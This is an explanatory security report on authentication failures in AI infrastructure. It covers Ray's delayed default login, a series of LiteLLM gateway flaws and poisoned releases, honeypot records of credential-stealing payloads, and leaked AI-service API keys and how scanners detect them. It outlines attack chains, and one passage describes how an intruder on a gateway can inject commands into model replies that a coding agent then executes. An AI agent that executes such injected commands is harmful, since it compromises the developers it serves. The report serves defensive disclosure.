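Anyscale kept its promise two years after making it. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, announced a login based on one secret access token shared by all the machines and users of a cluster. A month earlier, PyTorch Foundation (2025) had announced Ray's move to the foundation, which hosts open-source AI projects. Saglam, who works at Anyscale, described the login as "opt-out", which would mean on unless the user turned it off, but it shipped turned off. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treats that default as a flaw in its own right, with a severity score of 9.3.

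| Ray version | Date | Login |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Until November 2025 | None built in |
| 2.52.0 | 26 November 2025 | Available, off by default |
| 2.59.0 | 2 October 2026 | On by default for some local clusters |
| 2.61 | Next stage of the change | On by default for every cluster |

Ray 2.59.0 turns on a login by default in only some cases. According to Ray's guide to that version, a Python script that starts a new cluster on the developer's own machine now creates an access token automatically. Someone who starts a head node by hand gets a login only if an access token already exists on the machine. Otherwise, Ray prints a warning and runs without a login. People commonly start multi-machine clusters this way, so the users with the most to lose can still end up with a cluster that has no login.

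According to Ray's guide to version 2.61, a head node will not start without an access token unless the operator has explicitly turned the login off. In late 2026, however, the newest release listed on pepy.tech's download-tracking page, *ray*, was still 2.59.0.

### What the trusted network gets right, and where it fails

Anyscale was right that a login can't make Ray safe on its own. The access token never expires, Ray stores it in plain text, and it crosses the network in readable form unless the traffic is separately encrypted. Anyone who holds the token has full access, so it doesn't limit what a dishonest colleague or a laptop thief can do. Ray's developers still tell operators to isolate the cluster, and that advice works well when someone has the job of following it. Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform, for example, applies network restrictions to Ray by default, so a data scientist who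 starts a cluster doesn't have to design a firewall.

The assumption fails when the person starting the cluster has no such platform and does not know that one is needed. It can also fail for someone who never exposes Ray. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes how a malicious web page could run commands on a developer's laptop through DNS rebinding, a browser attack that also threatened Ollama in the NemoClaw case. Ray tried to block browsers by rejecting requests whose sender gave a name beginning with "Mozilla", as browsers do. Firefox and Safari let a page's code change that name, so a malicious page could get past the check in those browsers.

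Here the network was private, but the attack came from inside it, through the developer's own browser. Version 2.52.0 fixed the faulty check. The new login would also have stopped the attack, since the malicious page could neither read nor guess the access token. On 17 August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It gave federal agencies until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

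An internal network poses a milder version of the same problem. Saglam points out that every machine inside the boundary is in effect authorised to submit work, so an intruder who takes over any one of them can control the cluster. In 2026 Saglam called isolation and authentication "complementary controls", a clear change of emphasis from the company's 2023 statement.

The remaining objection is that a login would create a false sense of security. It might tempt some operators to open clusters they would otherwise have kept private, but it would also have given a barrier to those who had already opened theirs, knowingly or not. Nobody has measured how many operators a login would tempt, while ShadowRay shows that hundreds of clusters were already open. On this evidence, Anyscale's default was not defensible, although its design was.

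### What a login by default costs developers

The strongest practical objection to a login was that it would break existing setups. Every machine in a cluster and every program that connects to it, including performance monitoring systems, needs the same access token. Under version 2.61, a worker without the token cannot join the cluster, and a client set to use no login cannot connect to a cluster that requires one. Teams that assemble clusters by hand have to distribute the token before they upgrade.

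Some of this burden falls on people who followed the old advice. An operator who put a proxy with its own login in front of Ray may prefer to leave Ray's login off. But if the proxy passes on its login header, Ray will reject the request, and the operator has to change the proxy to remove the header.

Much of the rest is automated. Ray's tool for launching clusters on rented machines copies the access token to each of them. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, Ray's companion software can generate a random access token and set up the cluster to use it. PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API* documents a precedent, a model server that turns its login on by default and writes the keys to a file when it starts. Ray did require real work, particularly for clusters of many machines, but that doesn't explain why a local cluster on one laptop had to wait until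 October 2026.

### The same argument over databases

The makers of MongoDB and Elasticsearch, two widely used database systems, faced this argument years earlier. Both systems could run without a login, and operators were supposed to keep them on private networks. In January 2017 attackers emptied tens of thousands of open MongoDB databases and left notes demanding bitcoin. They soon did the same to Elasticsearch servers.

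From version 3.6, released at the end of 2017, MongoDB by default accepted connections only from the machine it ran on, but the login remained optional on copies that users installed themselves. This protects operators who never need remote access, but not those who open the database to other machines and forget to require a login. In July 2020 an automated attack known as "Meow" wiped thousands of open databases, including many running MongoDB.

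Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, went further. It stopped charging for its login feature in 2019. Version 8.0, released in February 2022, turned the login on by default and generated a password and encryption certificates during installation. Ray's developers are now taking much the same approach by having the software create a secret for the user.

The comparison with databases has limits. A database login can give each user different permissions, whereas Ray's shared access token gives every user full control. An open Ray cluster is also more dangerous than an open database because an intruder gains control of the machines as well as access to the data, so the case for requiring a login by default is stronger for Ray.

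New defaults affect only users who upgrade. Versions 2.56.1 and 2.55.1, which still leave the login off by default, made up roughly a quarter of Ray downloads in the latest three months covered by pepy.tech. Those figures include automated downloads by testing systems, so they don't measure how many clusters run either version.

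## LiteLLM: a gateway that accepted invalid and default keys

LiteLLM, a free gateway from BerriAI, can check a key on every request, unlike Ollama, which has no login on its local API, and Ray, which went without one for years. But in early 2026, about one in ten LiteLLM servers on the public internet accepted a sample key from the manual, and a separate fault let callers in with a made-up key. These failures matter more on a gateway than on a single model server because a gateway stores credentials for every provider an organisation uses.

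### Why organisations put a gateway in front of their providers

Suppose a company has twelve applications and rents models from three providers. If every application calls every provider directly, the company must maintain 36 connections, each with a copy of a key, and its developers must write requests in several formats. With a gateway, all twelve applications send requests in one format to one address. The gateway picks the provider, adds that provider's key and forwards the request. It can also log requests and hold each team to a budget. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a study for the security company Wiz, reports that LiteLLM connects to more than 100 providers and is present in about a third of cloud environments.

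The provider keys stay on the gateway. Each application or team gets a "virtual key", which works only on the gateway and can have a spending limit. This is safer than copying the provider keys into every application. If an application leaks its virtual key, the administrator can revoke that key alone, and a spending limit, if set, caps what a thief can spend before then. The administrator holds a master key, which can create virtual keys and change the gateway's settings.

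However, a single break-in can expose everything the gateway holds. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* calls this "credential concentration". A gateway may also have permissions in the company's cloud account and connections to internal tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI applications use outside tools and data. Microsoft (2026) also lists the password to the gateway's database, which holds records of the virtual keys, among the things a break-in can expose. An attacker who breaks into an Ollama server mostly gets free use of its models, but one who breaks into a gateway can steal provider keys that keep working after the gateway is repaired, until the owner replaces them.

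### The sample key in the manual

In February 2026, Shriki scanned 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the public internet and found that 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the sample master key from LiteLLM's documentation. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026), 191 of these required no key at all. The other 103 required a key but accepted the published sample.

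Those 103 operators were in some ways worse off than the 191, because their gateways appeared to be protected. The gateways would refuse a request sent without a key, so a test that sends one would indicate that the login works. The sample key appears throughout LiteLLM's quick-start guides, and Expert Insights reports that two common ways of installing the program still set it as the master key. If an operator follows the guide and never changes the key, any other reader of the guide can control the gateway.

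LiteLLM gave every caller administrator access on the servers with no key configured. That makes some sense on a developer's own laptop, where the only caller is the owner, and Ollama's design relies on the same assumption. But on a public address, it gives strangers administrator access too. LiteLLM could have given unidentified callers the fewest permissions instead.

Besides using the models, LiteLLM administrators can write "guardrails", which are checks on prompts and replies, as short Python programs that the gateway runs. The route for testing a guardrail searched the program for forbidden patterns and ran it in a sandbox, a restricted environment. The route for registering a guardrail ran the program as soon as it arrived, without either protection. This flaw is CVE-2026-59821. On an older version of LiteLLM that still had the sample key, a stranger could use the key and this flaw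 to take full control of the container running the gateway.

The 9.6% figure covers only gateways visible from the internet, and many companies keep theirs on private networks. Some of the 294 may have been honeypots. The scan could not show how many servers held provider keys worth stealing.

### A failed check that counted as a pass

CVE-2026-59822 affected gateways whose operators had set a strong master key. It came from a second login that LiteLLM used only for MCP requests.

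The second login existed because two kinds of caller needed to use MCP tools. Some had a LiteLLM key. Others had signed in to an outside service, such as the code-hosting site GitHub, and had an access token from that service. LiteLLM could not check these tokens because it had not issued them, so it was supposed to pass them to the tool and let the outside service decide whether to accept them.

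The program first checked each credential as a LiteLLM key. A credential that failed could be a genuine access token issued elsewhere or simply invalid, but the code did not distinguish between the two. It discarded the error, created an empty permissions record for the caller, and continued as though the caller had logged in. Shriki found that a single character was enough to open a session, and confirmed the fault on hundreds of public servers.

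The empty record made the flaw worse because it contained no restrictions, so the caller could use every tool that the operator had opened to all users. A more cautious program would have treated an empty list of permissions as granting none. LiteLLM's documentation recommended opening tools to all users if they were what it described as low-risk, such as calendars and internal knowledge bases. An internal knowledge base may well be low-risk when only logged-in employees can use it, but the flaw also opened it to strangers. Depending on what the operator had connected, a caller might also have been able to query a database or read private code.

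The flaw did not make the caller an administrator, so an attacker could not use it to reach the guardrail flaw. Expert Insights stresses this limit, which is easy to miss when one study covers both flaws.

Fallback code, which decides what a program does when its first attempt fails, often causes this kind of fault. In most software, a fallback keeps things running, as when a web page that can't load a photo shows a blank box instead. But a login check that carries on after a failure lets the caller in. A safer design would have kept the unrecognised credential but granted no access until the outside service accepted it, and then only to that service's tools.

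Duplicate paths add to the danger. LiteLLM's main login would have refused the same credential, so an operator who tested it there would have seen a correct refusal. The guardrail flaw had a similar cause, because only one of two routes to the same function had the safety checks. vLLM's API key also protects only some addresses on a server. In each case a developer had written a sound check, but some requests did not go through it. Sending every request through one shared check before any feature handles it removes most opportunities for this mistake, although developers usually build a second path to handle exceptions like LiteLLM's outside credentials.

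### What BerriAI fixed and what it left alone

BerriAI fixed the guardrail flaw in version 1.82.0 in February 2026, which also stopped treating unidentified callers as administrators. It fixed the MCP login flaw in version 1.84.0 in April, but the public CVE record did not appear until 8 July. Wiz's honeypots had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw the day before, about ten weeks after the fix. Operators who update only when a CVE appears would therefore have learned of the flaw after attackers did. Wiz explains that attackers read the fixes in open-source code and work out the flaws from them.

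On 2 September the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added CVE-2026-59822 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, had been on the list since June. A listing means the agency has evidence of exploitation, but it doesn't include the number of victims. Wiz's published evidence for the MCP flaw is also fairly thin. Its example is a request for the gateway's list of models, which the faulty MCP login did not guard, so the request looks more like a misdirected attempt than a successful break-in.

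BerriAI did not change "pass-through" routes, which let an administrator set the gateway to forward requests to any address, including addresses inside the company's network and the cloud machine's metadata service. That service gives programs on the machine temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. It accepts requests that come from the machine, including those the gateway forwards. Amazon's newer version also requires special headers as a defence against forwarded requests, but LiteLLM can forward the caller's headers too.

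Shriki does not count this as a vulnerability, because administrators may have good reasons to forward requests to internal servers. That is reasonable if only trusted people are administrators. The sample master key undermines this assumption, so it is the more serious of the two things BerriAI did not change. LiteLLM could generate a random master key during installation, as Elasticsearch does with its password.

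### Accounts with too much power

On 13 October 2026 the security company Check Point published two more flaws, which Palmer described in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (2026). An attacker needed an account on the gateway to exploit them, but any account was enough.

The first, CVE-2026-35029, was a missing authorisation check. The endpoint that changes the gateway's settings checked that callers had logged in, but not that they were administrators. Anyone with a junior developer's key, including a thief, could change the settings to make the gateway load and run malicious code. PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Proxy Misconfig Enables Remote Code Execution (CVE-2026-35029)* gives 1.83.0 as the first version without the flaw, so a fix was already available when Check Point's account appeared.

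CVE-2026-59823 let a caller change where the gateway sent its requests. The gateway adds a provider's key to each request, so a redirected request would deliver the key to the attacker. Hammouchi and Lenzini describe a similar earlier flaw in LiteLLM, CVE-2024-6587, in which the gateway could forward a request to the wrong place with the provider's credential attached.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes another chain of three flaws, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, that let an ordinary user become an administrator and then run code on the server. Obsidian's researchers also showed how an intruder could attack the people using the gateway. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands from the model's replies on a developer's computer. Those replies pass through the gateway, so an intruder there can insert their own commands. A swapped model on an Ollama server creates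 the same risk, but a compromised gateway can expose all of a company's developers at once.

Companies install a gateway partly to give people different permissions and budgets, and authorisation flaws like these remove those differences. The operator then has to protect every account as carefully as the administrator's.

The newest flaw, CVE-2026-145672, let a caller read files on the gateway without logging in. Its severity score is 10, the maximum, and the readable files might include the configuration containing the provider keys. OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026), an online catalogue of software flaws, listed it on 6 December. Nobody was known to have exploited it that day.

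| Flaw | What the caller needed | What the caller could do | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-59821 | Administrator access | Run code on the gateway | 1.82.0 |
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any account | Change settings and run code | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Any account | Redirect requests and collect provider keys | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Any text in place of a key | Use tools open to all users | 1.84.0 |
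| CVE-2026-145672 | Nothing | Read files | 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6, 1.106.5 |

### What attackers sent to decoy gateways

Hammouchi and Lenzini built a honeypot called InferD and ran it on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. It imitated 14 AI services, including LiteLLM, Ollama and the APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic. InferD answered with prepared replies and never ran anything a visitor sent. The operating system blocked it from opening outside connections, so an attacker could not use it to attack anyone else.

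The honeypot received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. About 71% of the addresses sent only one request, and 64% of all requests were for either a list of models or the server's front page. But three addresses together sent 601 requests to the imitation LiteLLM, each containing a program built to collect cloud and AI credentials.

All 601 requests used LiteLLM's feature for testing the connection to an MCP tool. Some MCP tools are programs that the gateway starts on its own machine. To test such a tool, the gateway ran whatever command the request named. A caller who could reach this feature could therefore make the gateway run any program, a flaw identified as CVE-2026-42271.

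The program was designed to check a machine for environment variables under about 80 names that commonly hold secrets, starting with LiteLLM's own, and then read LiteLLM's configuration file. It could also recognise keys by their opening characters, whatever the owner had named them. Next, it would try to obtain the machine's cloud identity and use it to open the company's secret stores, which hold passwords and keys for other programs. A second version appeared three days after the first and added searches for Microsoft's cloud and for Kubernetes, so somebody was still developing the program.

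The program put the stolen data in the description of a fake tool and returned it as the answer to the connection test. An operator watching for suspicious outgoing connections would have seen none, because the data left in the reply to an incoming request.

Hammouchi and Lenzini call the deployment a test of the honeypot and make no claims about how common such attacks are, since they ran one server for a short period and saw only three relevant addresses. All three used the same distinctive client name, which suggests shared tools, but the researchers do not conclude that one person controlled them. The honeypot could also issue marked keys that would reveal a thief who used them, but nobody used one. The researchers attribute this to not having placed any keys where thieves would look. A skilled attacker could also have recognised the honeypot by asking it a question that required reasoning,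 and then left.

Other decoys received similar attacks. Over 90 days, Wiz recorded attackers using the same connection test to install a cryptocurrency miner, and their program also returned its output in the description of a fake tool. Several groups might have had the same idea, or they might have shared code. Some visitors tried the sample master key and asked the model to name itself, which would show them what kind of access they had found. Others read the master key from the running program's memory, where a disk search would have missed it, so whoever wrote those tools knew how LiteLLM works internally.

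Honeypots run by the security company Zenity Labs received hundreds of attempted attacks on LiteLLM in six weeks. Agile Brand Guide's *Zenity Labs Reveals How Attackers are Weaponizing Enterprise AI Infrastructure* reports that these included a coordinated campaign against CVE-2026-35029, the settings flaw that requires an account to exploit.

Decoys show only what attackers attempt, but Microsoft investigated a real break-in that went much as the decoys suggest. The attackers probably entered through the connection test, which normally requires a login. On some servers, attackers could bypass the login through a second flaw, this one in Starlette, web software that LiteLLM relies on. They read the gateway's environment variables and found provider keys, the master key and the database password. They used the password to copy the records of models and virtual keys, and installed a miner and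 a way to get back in.

Microsoft recommends protecting a gateway as strictly as an organisation's most sensitive store of secrets. It tells operators to keep the management pages off the internet, give each team a virtual key with a spending limit, and move provider keys from environment variables to a managed secret store. A secret store gives only partial protection because the gateway has to read the keys to use them, so an intruder who can run code as the gateway can usually read them too. The program that InferD captured already included steps for searching secret stores. Spending caps set at the provider help because they still work after a key is stolen.

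### Poisoned releases

In March 2026 attackers found a way to reach the same keys without going through the gateway's login. They published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers install software. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), they had obtained LiteLLM's publishing credential through Trivy, a security scanner that had been compromised, possibly by the same attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers appeared to have uploaded the files directly, bypassing the project's usual release process.

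The malicious code collected environment variables, cloud credentials and database passwords and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In 1.82.7, it ran only when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) explains that installing 1.82.8 was enough to run the code. *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (Sonatype, 2026) reports that the exposure lasted at least two hours and that the package had about three million downloads a day. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, a count of possible victims rather than confirmed thefts.

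A strong master key would have made no difference, because the operators installed the malicious code themselves and it ran with the gateway's permissions. Blocking outgoing connections to unknown addresses could have stopped the data from leaving, but it would not have stopped the program that InferD captured.

The attack also complicates the usual advice to install updates immediately. An operator who updated on the morning of 24 March could have received the malicious version, but waiting a day would have avoided it. With the same one-day delay, the operator would still have had April's fix for the MCP login flaw more than two months before Wiz saw anyone try to exploit it. A short delay therefore seems sensible for routine updates, but not for fixes to flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

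It happened again on 21 October, this time through the official release process. LiteLLM's own systems built and signed the malicious version 1.107.0, so checking the signature would not have exposed it. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the code also took provider keys from the gateway's database and ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. PyPI offered the version for less than two hours, and infected container images stayed available for about an hour longer. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads and says that the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, to see which AI models they could reach.

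Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a mistake by LiteLLM's staff. On 27 May somebody put a configuration file in a public code repository, and the file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. That system held a GitHub access token with unrestricted permissions, belonging to the owner of the organisation's account. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' access tokens. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but a few days earlier staff had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster. Any two engineers could now approve a release, so the two stolen tokens were enough to approve one.

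The staff noticed the exposed file quickly in May. They removed it and marked its keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. It still worked when the attacker used it on 10 October, four and a half months later.

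## Keys for AI services published in public code

On 13 July 2025, Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, accidentally published an API key for xAI, the company that makes the Grok models. The key was in a program called agent.py, which he put on a public GitHub page. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the key let anyone use at least 52 of xAI's models, including one created four days earlier. LiteLLM's staff also published a master key by accident in May 2026.

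GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, flagged the key first. Philippe Caturegli, a consultant at the security company Seralys, then emailed Elez, and the code disappeared from GitHub soon afterwards. The key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its article on 14 July. Elez had access to sensitive databases at several government agencies, but the key was for xAI's models, not those databases.

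An earlier xAI key stayed usable for much longer. On 2 March 2025, GitGuardian alerted an xAI employee to a key in the employee's public code. The key still worked on 30 April, so GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

### Why deleting the code does not help

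Most leaks start when a developer testing a program writes a key into the code or a settings file beside it, intending to move it later. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) cites a survey of 109 developers in which 30.3% had come across a leaked secret, meaning an API key, password or other credential.

GitHub stores a project in a repository, which contains the current files and a history of saved versions, called commits. If a developer deletes a file that contains a key, the next commit leaves the file out, but earlier commits still include it. Anyone who can read a public repository can also read its earlier commits.

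Copies of a leaked key also spread beyond the repository. GitHub's *Secret leakage risks* lists other users' copies of the project, backups and automated build logs as places where the key can end up. Search engines and scanning services also index public repositories. Taking down the whole repository, as happened with Elez's code, does not remove copies that other people have already made.

A key may have spread before the developer publishes anything. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed data that attackers had stolen from 6,943 developers' machines and build servers. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Because an owner can't trace every copy, the safe response is to revoke the key and issue a new one.

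### How a scanner recognises a key

A scanner first looks for text in a known format. Many providers start their keys with a fixed prefix, which makes the keys easy to find and hard to confuse with anything else. Other keys look like any long string of letters and digits.

For less distinctive keys, scanners often measure how random the text is, usually with Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of the string taken up by character *i*. A placeholder made of forty x's scores 0, while a long random string of the 16 hexadecimal digits scores close to 4. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that combined patterns with an entropy test. The test filters out many placeholders, but it can't distinguish a key from a checksum, a random-looking code used to verify a file. Some scanners therefore also use machine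 learning to judge the surrounding text.

Finally, the scanner checks whether the key is valid by using it to send the provider a harmless request, such as a lookup of the account it belongs to. If the provider accepts the request, the key works. A refusal may mean that the owner has revoked the key or that the string was never a key.

Scans that don't check whether the secrets they find are valid can be very misleading. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026) reports a scan of 52,895 widely used public container images, which flagged at least one secret in 76.9% of them. The researchers examined 1,100 of the flagged secrets by hand and judged only three to be plausible working credentials. About 60% were checksums and operating-system data, and much of the rest was test material.

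In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the home pages of about 10 million websites for credentials to 14 services and checked the results with the providers. Of roughly 2 million candidates, 1,748 worked. Most of the false hits came from a broad pattern for GitHub's access tokens that also matched ordinary tracking codes. OpenAI's keys are more distinctive, and 181 of the 1,037 candidates worked. The researchers believe most of the others were real keys that their owners had already revoked or replaced.

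Scanners also have no validity check for many services, so a company that replaces only the keys a scanner has confirmed will leave some working keys in place. GitGuardian reports that no check is available for 46% of the leaked secrets it rates as critical. That share depends on GitGuardian's own risk scores, and GitGuardian sells tools for ranking such secrets.

### What GitGuardian counted in 2025

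GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, an increase of 81%. They included 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer, and more than 130,000 for Hugging Face.

These figures count detections, and many of the keys may no longer have worked. GitGuardian accepts matches from its most precise detectors without further checks. For error-prone detectors, it counts a secret only if it judges the first occurrence valid. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes GitGuardian's previous annual count as "a vendor measurement, not a census", because the total depends on the detectors and on the rules for duplicates.

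GitGuardian's growth figure depends on how the company filters out false positives. It originally counted 23,770,171 secrets for 2024 in its previous report. It has since reprocessed its older data with a better filter, which cut that year's total to about 21 million. Comparing the totals as first published would give a rise of 21% instead of 34%. The 34% is the better figure because it applies the same filter to both years.

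The 81% rise for AI services is less certain. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, so it may now recognise keys that it would previously have put in a general category. In the report, AI services also made up 3.4% of the secrets that GitGuardian could link to a named provider, or about 540,000. This is less than half the headline number, so the two figures probably use different definitions of an AI service. Growth rates for single companies are even less certain. The report gives a 1,255% rise in keys to Brave Search, a search service that AI applications use, while a GitGuardian blog post gives 135%.

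Much of the increase in the overall total came from more people writing more code. Active developers on public GitHub rose by 33% to 22.8 million, and commits rose by 43% to 1.94 billion. Secrets per developer therefore stayed at about 1.25, while secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Since 2021, however, secrets have grown by 152% and developers by 98%, so the rate per developer has risen over those four years.

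The number of leaked AI keys grew faster than the amount of code. If the 81% figure is right, the number of AI-service secrets per commit rose by about 27%. The most likely reason is that more projects now use AI services, so there are more keys to leak. The figures don't show that developers are more careless with AI keys than with others, because nobody knows how many AI keys exist.

GitGuardian also reports that 3.2% of commits listing Claude Code as a co-author leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. But its monthly figures peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%. A yearly average can't be higher than the highest month, so the yearly and monthly figures must come from different counting methods.

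The monthly rates are more informative because they show the gap closing. In August, the leak rate for Claude Code commits was about 2.4 times the rate for commits by people alone. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, almost the same as the rate for people alone. Claude Code commits were about twice as long for much of the year, so the leak rate per line of code may have differed little. GitGuardian notes that the fall followed the release of a new Claude model in late September, but the timing doesn't prove that the model caused it. GitGuardian also cautions that developers still decide what to publish.

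Configuration files for MCP were a new source of leaks. These files list the outside tools an AI application may use, and many setup guides tell users to put the keys for those tools in the same file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 worked. About one in seven of the working secrets was a database connection string, which can contain a username and password and so expose private data directly.

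The table shows how far apart detected and working secrets can be.

| Source | Where the researchers looked | Detected | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian | MCP files on public GitHub | 24,008 | 2,117 (8.8%) |
| GitGuardian | Private code servers and image stores left open | 80,000 | 10,000 (about 13%) |
| Demir and colleagues | Websites, OpenAI keys only | 1,037 | 181 (18%) |
| Demir and colleagues | Websites, all 14 services | About 2 million | 1,748 (0.09%) |
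| Kapelinski and colleagues | Sample of hits in container images | 1,100 | 3 judged plausible (0.3%) |

### What GitHub blocks and what gets through

GitHub scans public repositories for secrets for free. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* explains that some alerts go to the repository's owner and others go straight to the company that issued the key, which can then revoke it without waiting for the owner. According to Demir and colleagues, cloud providers such as Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure respond to public leaks by disabling the keys automatically, notifying the owners, or both.

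Automatic revocation works only after a key has become public. GitHub's push protection checks commits earlier, as a developer uploads them, and blocks any that contain a recognised secret. GitGuardian thinks the blocking helps explain why the number of secrets per repository has stayed fairly stable. But developers can override the block, and GitHub has to add each provider's key format before push protection can recognise it.

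This delay affects new AI companies in particular. GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support and adds additional validators* (2025) announced push protection for xAI's keys on 5 August, about three weeks after Elez's leak. GitHub didn't add DeepSeek's keys to its standard patterns until August or September 2025, according to its *Secret Protection expands default pattern support* (2025). It added keys for the model company Cohere in the same period, but without push protection. GitGuardian's count of 113,000 leaked DeepSeek keys covers the whole year, so it doesn't show how many leaks GitHub would have prevented by adding the keys earlier.

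Scanners can also miss keys outside ordinary code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. A skill's author may write a key into the plain-language instructions, or the skill's code may print a key into the text that the model reads. Existing scanners do not cover either route.

A familiar key format does not guarantee protection either. In May 2026 KrebsOnSecurity reported that a contractor for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had kept a public GitHub repository containing credentials for several highly privileged government accounts at AWS, a long-established vendor.

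### Keys that leak outside the code repository

A key can appear on a website even when the developer has kept it out of the source code. Before publishing a site, developers often run a build tool that combines many scripts into one file, called a bundle. A badly configured tool can copy a key from a private setting into the bundle, which every visitor's browser downloads. Demir and colleagues found 84% of exposures in JavaScript files, the scripts that browsers run, and 62% of those were in bundles. A scan of the repository would miss a key that the build tool added later.

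The keys exposed on websites stayed public for an average of 12 months. Some keys are on web pages intentionally because providers issue them for use in browsers, including the Google API keys that could later be used to access the Gemini models. Demir and colleagues focused on services where an exposed key could cause serious harm, such as by giving someone control of cloud accounts or payments.

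Mobile apps have a similar problem, since anyone can download an app and examine its contents. *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,950 Android apps and found 120 that gave outsiders unrestricted use of the language model behind them. Exposed keys are one cause, but some apps limited access poorly in other ways.

Sites that host AI applications can also spread keys from one project to another. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face and two similar sites. It found 3,418 different secrets written into 4,846 applications, even though Hugging Face scans for secrets. In one case, an official application from the hosting company Replicate had a Hugging Face access token in its container image. The same token turned up in the images of 76 other applications, because new images often build on old ones and include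 their files.

Hugging Face tells developers to store keys in its settings instead of their code, but even if they do, a program can still print a key to its log, and outsiders could read the logs. Gu and colleagues flagged 936 applications that might do this and confirmed 94 leaks in a sample of 500. A notebook, which stores code alongside its results, can also expose a key if its author saves the printed output.

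In November 2025, the security company Flare scanned Docker Hub, the library that Kapelinski and colleagues studied. Techzine reports that Flare found keys in 10,456 images and that AI keys were the most common type, at almost 4,000. Some gave access to live company systems. The total may be too high, because Kapelinski and colleagues' hand check showed that a scanner's count can include many strings that are not credentials.

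Published keys can also end up in training data. Truffle Security, which makes a widely used scanner, reported about 12,000 live keys and passwords in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. Demir and colleagues argue that the report probably overstates the danger because it does not separate sensitive keys from those meant to be public. The report also misses keys that appear only when a browser runs a page's scripts.

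A model may reproduce some of its training data. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* tested successive releases of OLMo, a family of openly available models, and found that deliberate attempts to extract secret keys succeeded more often on a later release. Revoking an exposed key makes it useless wherever it appears, whereas deleting the original web page does not remove the key from a model that has already learned it.

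### Why leaked keys keep working

Many owners never revoke a leaked key. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. One heading in its report gives the 64% as a share of all secrets leaked in 2022, but GitGuardian retested only those it had confirmed as working. The figure also covers every type of credential, so it may not hold for AI keys.

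GitGuardian's web page for the report shows a similar pattern for later years, with 66% of secrets from 2023 still working, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. If owners behaved similarly each year, about a quarter of working keys stop working fairly soon, and the rest do so gradually. An owner who doesn't respond to the first warning may leave the key active for years.

Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of affected websites. Within two weeks, the number of exposed keys on the sites had fallen by half, but the number of keys that still worked had fallen by only 26%. Exposures of OpenAI keys fell by 71%, although many owners removed the key from the page without revoking it. About six months after the emails, 660 of the original 1,175 working keys were still active. Flare's *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* reports that 75% of developers who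 removed a secret from a container image did not revoke or replace it.

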